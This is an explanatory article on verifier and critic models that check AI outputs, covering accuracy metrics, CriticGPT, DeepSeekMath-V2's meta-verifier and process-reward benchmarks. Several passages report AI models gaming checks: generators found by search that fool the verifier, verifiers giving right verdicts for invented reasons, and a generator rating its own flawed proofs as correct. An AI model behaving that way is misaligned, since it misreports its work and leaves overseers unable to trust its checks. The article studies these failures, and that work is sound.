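# Verifier and critic models: how they check AI outputs, and how long inputs and heavy workloads affect them

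## What does a verifier do, and how is its accuracy measured?

A verifier is an AI model that reads the output of another model, the generator, and accepts it, rejects it or gives it a score used to make that decision. A critic is a verifier that also describes what is wrong. Developers use these models to pick the best of many candidate answers, to supply the reward in training, and to check work that nobody has time to read. A verifier's reliability depends on how many errors it finds and how much correct work it rejects. It also depends on whether its accuracy drops when the text is very long, or when training has pushed the generator towards whatever the verifier accepts.

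*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem in which Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and 16 people share them equally. The task is to find how many cookies each person eats. Suppose a generator answers in three steps. It first calculates that four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, then that 8 dozen is 8 × 12 = 92 cookies, and finally that 92 cookies divided among 16 people is 5.75, or about 6 each. The final answer of 6 is right, but the second step is wrong because 8 × 12 is 96, and rounding 5.75 to 6 hides the error.

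An LLM judge is a general language model that is prompted to decide whether a solution is correct, with no special training for the job. Its prompt may contain a rubric, which is a single written requirement such as "the solution converts dozens into cookies correctly". *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tests LLM judges on verdicts about single rubrics. A reward model is a verifier whose score is used to train the generator or to select among its outputs. These names overlap in practice. An LLM judge that explains its verdict is also a critic, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward model" and "verifier" interchangeably.

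### Answers, steps, scores and critiques

A verifier that checks only the final answer accepts the cookie solution, while one that checks each step should reject it at step two. The two methods disagree much more often on harder problems. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of Olympiad-level problems. Newer models presumably make fewer errors at any given difficulty, but a correct answer is still weaker evidence of correct reasoning as problems get harder.

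When a verifier checks individual steps, it can be unclear how to grade a step that reasons correctly from an earlier mistake. Step three of the cookie solution, for example, divides correctly but starts from a wrong number. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by asking only for the earliest error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,860 steps from model-written solutions to Olympiad-level problems, counts every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. Some process reward models (reward models that score each step) instead estimate the chance that a step leads to the right final answer. The slip in step two might barely lower such a score, since the solution arrives at 6 anyway. Pandit and colleagues object that this kind of score doesn't show whether the step itself is correct.

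Verifiers also differ in what they return. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) uses the term "discriminative verifier" for one that assigns each solution a single number, for instance between 0 and 1. The solution with the highest number is chosen, but the number doesn't show where an error is. A critic would write that 8 × 12 is 96, which a person can quickly check.

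Detecting a flaw and stating it are separate abilities. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured both in the same models, along with the ability to write a good answer. They found no clear trend of the gap between detecting flaws and stating them narrowing as models grew, and they concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. They tested 2022 models, mostly on summaries of short texts.

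A critic can also make the opposite mistake and reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. For example, it might reject the cookie solution on the ground that Beth makes a seventeenth person. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematical proofs, uses a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the errors named by a critic are real. When scoring required a sound reason as well as the right verdict, the share of invalid proofs that models were counted as correctly rejecting fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Scores based on verdicts alone therefore overstate critics' accuracy, at least in mathematics.

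This research is only a few years old. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem, had a trained verifier score them and submitted the highest-scoring one, which helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Accuracy began to fall with more than 400 samples, which they attributed to search finding solutions that fool the verifier. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues introduced written critiques. People looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they had model critiques, and they caught planted flaws 45% of the time instead of 27%. That same year, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps. Both gave similar rates of wrong answers, but correct reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human labels on single steps, and much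 work on process reward models followed.

### Is checking easier than generating?

Cobbe and colleagues assumed that verification is generally simpler than generation, and much of the case for letting models check models depends on this assumption. One of the test tasks that Saunders and colleagues used is a logic puzzle in which the solver must find an assignment of true-or-false variables that satisfies every clause in a list. Finding one may require trying a great many assignments, while checking one requires reading the clauses only once, and a single violated clause is enough to reject it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that a reliable checker can also be used to generate answers, by proposing candidates and testing each until one passes. Generation is harder than checking because of this search. Whether some shortcut always exists is the P versus NP question in computer science,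 which remains open.

The argument works best where right answers are scarce. Where they are plentiful, generating can be the easy side. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses graphs, meaning networks of points and lines, as its example. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Anyone can write down two graphs that are not isomorphic by giving them different numbers of lines. Deciding the matter for an arbitrary pair is much harder. (The paper calls it NP-hard, which is more than anyone has proved, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every pair, and that is enough for the point.)

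*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) collects similar cases from the theory of formal languages. For some kinds of grammar, producing a valid string by following the rules is quick, but checking whether a given string is valid can take exponential time. Generation is no longer quick when the string must also satisfy a constraint on its meaning, which is closer to the situation of a model answering a particular question.

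The evidence on whether language models are better at verifying than producing answers is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments with synthetic facts, models were better at verifying facts than at producing them, but only within a certain range of exposure to those facts in training. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which Pandit and colleagues see as grounds for some optimism.

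This standard is easy to meet, however. A verifier that accepts every step is correct on exactly the steps that the generator got right, so its accuracy equals the generator's. Its accuracy is higher if it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones, and on a solution where most steps are wrong, random guessing would probably achieve that.

The same study also found that the weaker verifiers accepted almost every step, and that the ranking of verifiers roughly followed the models' ability to solve such problems themselves. Human experts had similar trouble. Zheng and colleagues asked annotators only to find errors in finished solutions, but the annotators hesitated so much when unsure of the right approach that the team gave them reference solutions. Checking a hard proof seems to take much of the skill needed to write one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* explains that, outside fields with exact checks,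 a verifier's verdict is an approximate judgment of quality, so selecting outputs by it raises their expected quality without guaranteeing that any of them is correct.

### Counting the mistakes

A verifier can make a mistake by accepting a wrong output (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). For example, if a generator makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and the verifier rejects 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones, it makes 10 false acceptances and 95 false rejections.

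| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong claims | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

Error recall is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision of flags is the share of rejected outputs that are wrong, here 40 of 135, or just under 30%, so about seven in ten flagged claims are correct. The 865 accepted claims still contain 10 errors, an error rate of 1.2%, down from 5% before the check.

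Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, comes to 89.5%. It sounds respectable until one notices that a verifier that accepted everything would score 95%. Balanced accuracy removes this problem by averaging the share of correct outputs accepted (90%) and the share of wrong outputs rejected (80%). The verifier in the example gets 85%, and one that accepts everything gets 50%, the same as guessing. F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers:

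F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With 30% and 80% this gives 43%.

If the generator improves so that only 5 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, the same verifier catches 4 of the 5 errors and still rejects about 100 correct claims.

| Measure | 50 wrong claims | 5 wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Error recall | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Plain accuracy | 89.5% | 90% |
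| Precision of flags | 30% | 4% |
| F1, wrong claims as positive class | 43% | 7% |
| F1, correct claims as positive class | 94% | 95% |
| Errors left among accepted claims | 10 of 865 | 1 of about 897 |

Precision collapses because the false rejections come from the large pool of correct claims, and that pool does not shrink. If *w* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the error recall and *q* the share of correct claims rejected, then

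precision of flags = *w r* / (*w r* + (1 − *w*) *q*)

When 5 claims in 1,000 are wrong, the verifier would have to reject only 0.4% of correct claims, instead of 10%, for half of its flags to be right. Checking a good generator leaves fewer errors among the accepted claims, but a person following up the flags spends nearly all of their time on false alarms.

The best measure depends on what the verdicts are for. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue for using balanced accuracy when the purpose is to compare how often different generators misbehave. They reason that a judge measures a difference between two generators as the true difference multiplied by (recall − false alarm rate). For the verifier in the example, that factor is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so a true gap of 10 percentage points in error rates is measured as 7 points. Balanced accuracy is the same quantity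 on another scale, since the factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, and neither changes when errors become rarer.

In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A finds 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. B has higher accuracy and F1, but Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because its balanced accuracy is higher, at 81% to B's 75%. That seems right for ranking generators, but it is less clear for a team that has to read every flag. A finds 16 more violations than B but raises 64 more false alarms, and whether that is a good trade depends on how bad a missed violation would be.

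### Reading the numbers in papers

Papers differ on which class they call "positive", so the same figure can have opposite meanings. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), the true positive rate is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and Pandit and colleagues use the term in the same way. In the violations example, the positive class is the violation, so the true positive rate is the error recall. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) also labels a step 1 if it contains an error. A "false positive rate of 10%" can therefore mean that the verifier accepts a tenth of the incorrect work or that it rejects a tenth of the correct work. Cobbe and colleagues use "false positives" in yet another sense, for solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) avoids this ambiguity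 by using the terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection".

A verifier's F1 score depends on which class is treated as positive, so the same verifier on the same 1,000 claims scores either 43% or 94%. Zheng and colleagues also use "F1" for a measure that doesn't include precision. It is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on wrong ones, and Pandit and colleagues rename it "Balanced F1" to prevent confusion. Balanced F1 penalizes a verifier more than balanced accuracy does when the verifier is much more accurate on one class than the other. When GPT-4.1 judged single steps in *Hard2Verify*, its balanced accuracy was 56% but its Balanced F1 was only 25%, a gap typical of a verifier that accepts nearly everything.

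Verifiers that return a score can also be measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted as the acceptance threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, which is how *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on how rare errors are, but it also doesn't measure how well the threshold in use separates correct outputs from wrong ones. If every correct output scores 0.9 and every wrong one 0.8, the AUROC is 1, but a verifier that accepts anything above 0.5 still accepts every wrong output.

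Finally, a verifier's measured accuracy depends on whether a paper scores single steps or whole solutions. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will pass only about 35% of flawless ten-step solutions (0.9^10). A wrong solution is easier to catch than a wrong step, because flagging any step rejects the whole solution, even if the flagged step is correct. On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on single steps and 90% on whole solutions, but 71% when it had to name the first wrong step.

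## How are verifiers and critics trained?

To train a verifier, developers need a set of outputs, a label for each one, and a rule for adjusting the model when its verdict differs from the label. The labels usually take the most effort to produce. A script can easily compare a final answer with an answer key, but labelling a proof takes an expert, and no key exists for a written critique. When labels are easy to produce, a model can learn to match them without checking the work properly. Several of the methods below are attempts to solve this problem.

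### Scores learned from labels

The simplest kind to train is the discriminative verifier, whose single number *p* estimates the probability that a solution is correct. The label *y* is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a variant in which a language model learns to predict a token that stands for the label, and the probability of that token serves as the score.

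Where no answer key exists, people can compare two outputs instead. The model gives them scores *s*A and *s*B, and if people preferred A, the loss is

loss = −log σ(*s*A − *s*B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

The loss is 0.69 when the two outputs have equal scores and 0.13 when the preferred output scores 2 points higher. Training therefore pushes the preferred output's score above the other's.

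With either loss, the model learns any errors in the labels. If the label is based on the final answer, the model learns to score the cookie solution as correct, even though it contains the error 8 × 12 = 92. Labeling each step fixes this problem because the same cross-entropy loss then applies to each step, and step two gets *y* = 0. However, someone has to read every step to produce those labels.

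People can't tell from a bare score, whether for a step or a whole solution, what the score depends on. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-Align* that compressing human judgments into one number encourages reward models to rely on features that merely accompany quality, such as length or formatting. When a model has to write down its objections, people can at least inspect them.

### Critics trained on planted errors

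Grading a critique is hard. The grader has to know whether the bug it describes exists, and also whether the critique missed a worse one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, got around much of this by planting the bugs themselves. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a model of the GPT-4 family that read a question and a piece of Python code written by ChatGPT, quoted passages from the code and commented on what was wrong with them. OpenAI trained it in four steps:

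1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They had a critic model at hand and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques of the altered code together with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique caught the bug, whether it left out anything serious, whether it contained invented or petty complaints, and how helpful it was overall.
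3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward, adjusted the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Steps 2 to 4 are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI also used for ChatGPT, applied here to critiques instead of chat answers. The planted bugs seem to have mattered a great deal. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests, on both planted and natural bugs. The team suspects that contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to, and that this made the reward model worse.

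CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors. The contractors reported a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. Reviewers who worked alone made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the library in question. On code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

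For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, the best-known figure is a 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques, but OpenAI's documents differ on what the critiques were compared with. The paper's abstract describes the figure as a preference for model-written critiques over human ones. *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, describes it as a preference for CriticGPT's critiques over ChatGPT's. In either case, the advantage is much smaller than CriticGPT's advantage over people on planted bugs.

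Another test used ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. A second contractor without critiques gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison slightly favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three quarters of these flags didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

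CriticGPT also described bugs that didn't exist. It did so less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs and also contained more false or petty complaints, and they built a search procedure to control the balance. For each answer, it generates 28 candidate critiques by repeatedly making the model quote another passage and comment on it. It then selects the critique with the highest value of

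reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

Raising λ makes the critiques more thorough but less cautious, so users can change the balance without retraining the model. The team didn't know which setting would be best for producing training data. When a contractor edited CriticGPT's draft, the critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and had fewer invented bugs, which was a better combination than any setting of λ gave.

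Later work tried to address two weaknesses of this method. People must still grade many critiques, and planted bugs differ from the ones models make. The bugs that contractors planted were more severe on average and harder for people to spot. The code was also short, and the training focused on bugs that a critic could point to in one place.

### Rewarding the right verdict

Reinforcement learning can also work with labels on the verdict alone. The verifier reads the output, writes its reasoning, and ends with a verdict that a script can extract. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as the typical way to train reward models that write a critique before stating a preference. Nobody has to grade the critique, and the model can develop any reasoning that leads to correct verdicts.

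Many of these projects use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples a group of responses to the same input and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a verifier judges one solution eight times and six of the verdicts are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right verdict has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes the text of the six right responses more likely and that of the other two less likely. If all eight verdicts are right, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the example, even if half of the responses gave nonsensical reasons.

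### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the meta-verifier

The best-documented attempt to fix this is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs and had a DeepSeek model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to those with a fatal error or a critical gap.

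The verifier reads a problem and a proof, writes a summary of the issues it finds, and gives a score *s*′ on the same scale. If *s* is the expert's score, the reward is

R = R_format × R_score, with R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

R_format is 1 if the response contains both parts in the required form and 0 otherwise. A verifier that scores a fatally flawed proof as 0 gets a reward of 1, one that scores it as 0.5 gets 0.5, and one that accepts it fully gets 0.

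The formula does not score the issues the verifier describes. If a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that might be zero, a verifier could wrongly claim that the proof omits the base case of an induction, give it a score of 0, and still earn full reward. A verifier can earn a lot of reward this way because there are only three possible scores and wrong proofs often look shaky in general ways. Its critiques would be a poor guide for a person or model trying to repair the proof.

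Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier. Experts read the first verifier's analyses and scored their quality as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported issues existed and whether they justified the score. A model then learned to predict these quality scores, with the same kind of reward as before. Its output became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

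Because the factors are multiplied, the invented base-case complaint now earns nothing if the meta-verifier gives it 0, even though the score is right. Vague analyses also earn less. A right score with a half-justified analysis earns 0.5, the same as a well-justified analysis whose score is off by half a point. The final verifier was trained on both tasks, so it could check both proofs and analyses of proofs.

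On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting proof scores stayed the same. This suggests that stricter demands on the verifier's reasons didn't make its verdicts worse. The rise in quality is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier that produced the quality scores had also supplied the reward. Some of the gain could therefore come from analyses that score better without being more accurate. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after would settle this.

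### From verifier to generator

The verifier's score on a proof then became the reward for training a proof generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed the task so that the generator had to write a proof and then an analysis in the verifier's format, with its own score *s*′. The reward became

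R = R_format × (0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, R_score compares the score the generator gave its own proof with *s*, and R_meta is the quality of the generator's self-analysis. The table shows the reward for several cases where the format is correct and R_meta is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
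| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Admitting failure earns more reward than falsely claiming success, but a correct proof earns far more than an honest failure. The reward was designed this way so that a model scores highest by finding and fixing problems in its draft before finishing.

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to label new proofs. Shao and colleagues gradually replaced expert labeling with an automated procedure. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each new proof. Whenever an analysis reports an issue, the meta-verifier assesses that analysis several times, and the majority verdict decides whether the issue is real. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis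 finds a real issue, the label is 1. The remaining cases go to an expert or are left out. The procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that these agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks.

Repeating the analysis helps only with errors that the verifier has some chance of noticing. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 30 independent analyses will all miss it about 4% of the time (0.9^30). If the verifier never notices a certain kind of flaw, the procedure will label a proof with only that kind of flaw as correct however many analyses it collects, and the next verifier will learn from that label.

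The finished system was tested with heavy computation. It started with a pool of 64 proofs for each problem, wrote 64 analyses of each proof, and refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. These grades are better evidence than the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the team's own problems, because the team's final verifier graded that comparison and the generator had been trained to satisfy verifiers from the same series. However, the expert grades measure the performance of the whole system, not the meta-verifier's contribution to it.

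### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues measured the loophole outside mathematics, in reward models that compare two chatbot responses and explain which is better. In their example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic of two replies, but the reason it gives is that the reply uses bullet points. A second model checked each explanation against a reference explanation to decide whether the reward model had given the actual reason for the preference. The results below are for HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences.

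| Model and training | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for verdict | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for verdict and reason | 73.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained for the task | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, reward for verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, reward for verdict and reason | 76.3% | 29.2% |

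Rewarding only the verdict made the larger model's reasons worse, and the same happened on two other preference sets. It hardly changed the smaller model's reasons on HelpSteer3. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons improved the reasons in each case without reducing accuracy.

The absolute numbers are somewhat suspect because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. It had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model tested, at 5.6%, roughly as expected when a model grades itself against its own explanations. A reward model can also have a good reason that the reference doesn't mention. The differences between training methods are more trustworthy, but training with rewards for reasons also used Gemini 3 Pro's explanations, so part of the improvement may come from imitating its judgment more closely.

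*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) computes its reward by multiplying a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 does. *Judging the Justification* (2026) doesn't need reference explanations, which are expensive to collect. Its method samples several judgments with the same correct verdict, assesses whether each justification is valid and supports that verdict, and trains the model to prefer the stronger ones. A reward based only on verdicts would give no training signal here because it would score all these judgments the same.

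A model trained to judge written explanations can make mistakes or be exploited. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, avoid using such a judge for images. Their verifier decides whether a picture matches its description and, if it doesn't, draws a box around the faulty region. A simple rule scores the box by dividing the area it shares with a reference box by the total area the two boxes cover. Training with boxes gave nearly the same accuracy as training with written explanations and a judge model (0.671 and 0.670 on one benchmark, up from 0.654 before training), and computing a reward took 0.02 milliseconds instead of 20. Written proofs have no obvious equivalent of a box, although a line number might partly serve as one.

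Zhang and colleagues also object to multiplying the rewards. When the verdict is wrong, the product is zero, so the model learns nothing about its explanation. In their setting, an explanation counts only if the verifier correctly rejects a faulty image. A lenient verifier with an error recall of 20% would therefore get feedback on its explanations for only 20% of faulty images, although lenient verifiers most need to learn where errors are. Zhang and colleagues instead train verdicts and boxes as separate tasks, which raised accuracy from 0.671 to 0.680 for one model and from 0.661 to 0.668 for another. These gains are small, but the argument seems sound and would apply to other verifiers that start out accepting almost everything.

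### A small critic for table-reading errors

A team without a laboratory's resources can train a useful critic if the errors are narrow enough. In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied answers to questions about tables, in which models sometimes cite the wrong cell or skip a row they need. Prompting Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything barely helped, lowering the share of its responses with such errors from 14.0% to 12.5% on WTQ, a set of table questions. Checking only the final answer would miss nearly half of the faulty responses, because they still ended in the right answer.

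The team first used a larger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the judge. It had difficulty with long responses, so the team split each response wherever the generator had written "Wait", a word that reasoning models often use when they reconsider, and had the judge read one segment at a time. The judge also tended to agree with the response it was reading. Supplying the correct answer to the table question made it more reliable, and a manual inspection found it to be 92.7% accurate. But a critic in ordinary use doesn't have the correct answer, and calling a large model for every segment is expensive.

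They therefore trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on Qwen3-8B's responses to the WTQ training questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled each segment as containing an error or not. Training had two stages:

1. In the supervised warm-up, the small model learned to imitate Claude's written judgments on 2,000 segments, half of them with errors. The team had tried going straight to reinforcement learning, but the model then produced malformed output, such as the same formatting tags over and over.
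2. In reinforcement learning, the model judged 5,712 segments and earned reward when its verdict matched the label. It could reason in whatever way it liked.

Yang and colleagues tested the resulting critic on 3,600 segments from three generators and three sets of table questions, again with half of the segments containing errors. F1, with errors as the positive class, rose from 69.5% to 78.2%. The starting score was only slightly above the 66.7% that a critic would get on a balanced set by flagging every segment. The improvement carried over to generators and tables not used in training. Claude, given the correct answer, provided the test labels, so the score measures agreement with Claude's judgments, including any mistaken ones. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

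The more practical test was whether the critic improved the generators' responses. Each time the critic flagged a segment, the generator rewrote it, with a limit of eight tries. For a weak generator, Distill-Qwen-7B, the share of WTQ responses with table-reading errors fell from 46.0% to 30.6%, and answer accuracy rose from 49.5% to 54.0%. Qwen3-8B made fewer errors to begin with and improved less. Its error rate fell from 14.0% to 10.1%, and its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.3%. On financial tables, the same generator improved by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The critic was smaller than all three generators it helped, which suggests that narrow checks like this one can be much easier than producing the answer.

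The team also trained a version on errors that a set of rules had inserted into the responses. It did well on the generator and questions it had trained on, but did worse than the untrained model on financial tables and on a different type of generator. Yang and colleagues think it learned peculiarities of the inserted errors. CriticGPT was also trained on planted bugs, but it became better at finding natural ones than a comparable version of ChatGPT. One likely reason is that people wrote CriticGPT's bugs and tried to make them hard for a critic to find, whereas errors inserted by fixed rules tend to follow regular patterns.

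### One model that solves and criticises

A separate critic uses extra memory and has to process everything the generator writes. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a single model with 1.5 billion parameters to generate mathematical solutions and critique them. After each step of a solution, the model writes a short comment and scores the step as 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect).

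Training again began with imitation. The base model wrote 10,000 solutions, and GPT-5 commented on their steps. The team discarded solutions where GPT-5's judgement of the final answer disagreed with the answer key. Other filters removed malformed or very long examples, leaving 5,056. In reinforcement learning, the model received one reward for a correct final answer and a small one for keeping to the format. It also received a critique reward of 1 when it correctly judged whether its own final answer was right. This reward affected only the text of the critiques. Training alternated between solving and criticising every 40 steps so that the two goals interfered less.

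| Training | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 11.4% | 98.8% | 31.1% | 94.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without critique reward | 21.2% | 95.7% | 31.6% | 93.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with critique reward | 42.6% | 89.8% | 57.3% | 85.1% |

After imitation training, the model approved nearly everything it wrote. Training with the critique reward doubled the share of its wrong answers that it rejected, but also made it noticeably harsher on correct work. Balanced accuracy rose from 58% to 66% for answers and from 63% to 71% for steps, so the model had become better at telling right from wrong, not just stricter. It also solved 48.4% of problems on the first try, compared with 41.2% for the base model, although most of that gain presumably comes from the reward for correct answers.

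False alarms are still a problem. Step-level counts from Xu and colleagues imply that 57% of flagged steps were actually wrong without the critique reward and 49% with it. These figures rely on labels from GPT-5-mini, which is a strict judge. When the team had Claude Opus 4.7 relabel the steps for one competition, Claude marked 10.1% of them as wrong, while GPT-5-mini had marked 19.2%. By Claude's labels, only about a quarter of the steps that the model flagged in that competition were wrong. The experiment also covers only one small model and one training run.

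Its most interesting result is that the critiques of single steps improved although reinforcement learning rewarded only the mark for the final answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that the same can happen with a separate verifier, which labels every step and the whole solution but is rewarded only for the label on the whole solution. The paper argues that if a correct overall verdict depends on following which steps are valid, rewarding the verdict will favour reasoning that does so. Lai and colleagues may have seen so little benefit from rewarding verdicts because their task did not meet that condition, since bullet points can be enough to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. There are fewer shortcuts to knowing whether a long calculation ended in the right number, but a verifier could still learn to rely on signs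 that a wrong answer is more likely, such as a rambling solution or a problem that looks hard.

Xu and colleagues then tried using the marks for single steps as an extra reward for solving problems, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with the score for a whole proof. Success on the first try rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but success within eight tries fell from 67.6% to 67.1%, and they didn't consider this a robust gain. They don't establish why, but a reward that penalises about as many good steps as bad ones would be noisy.

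## How many errors do verifiers find in proofs and step-by-step reasoning?

Verifiers' accuracy is easiest to judge in mathematics, where experts can usually agree on whether a step is wrong. A solution often fits on one page and the verifier reads one at a time, so neither length nor workload explains the errors it misses. Good verifiers find roughly nine in ten errors in solutions to grade-school problems. But when checking hard university-level proofs, the best general models of mid-2026 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid ones, and some accepted over half.

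### Locating the first wrong step

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in December 2024, contains 3,400 model-written solutions split into numbered steps. The verifier must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. It gets no credit for rejecting a flawed solution but naming the wrong step. In one item, the problem asks for a whole number *n* from 0 to 180 with cos *n*° = cos 568°, which is 152. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°, but its next step replaces this with cos 28° by claiming that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign. The benchmark numbers steps from 0, so the verifier must return 2.

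Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more, and discarded the solution if no three of the five agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions, presumably including many of the hardest to judge, so ProcessBench scores probably slightly overstate how accurate verifiers are. The remaining solutions are short, averaging five to nine steps, and most errors come early.

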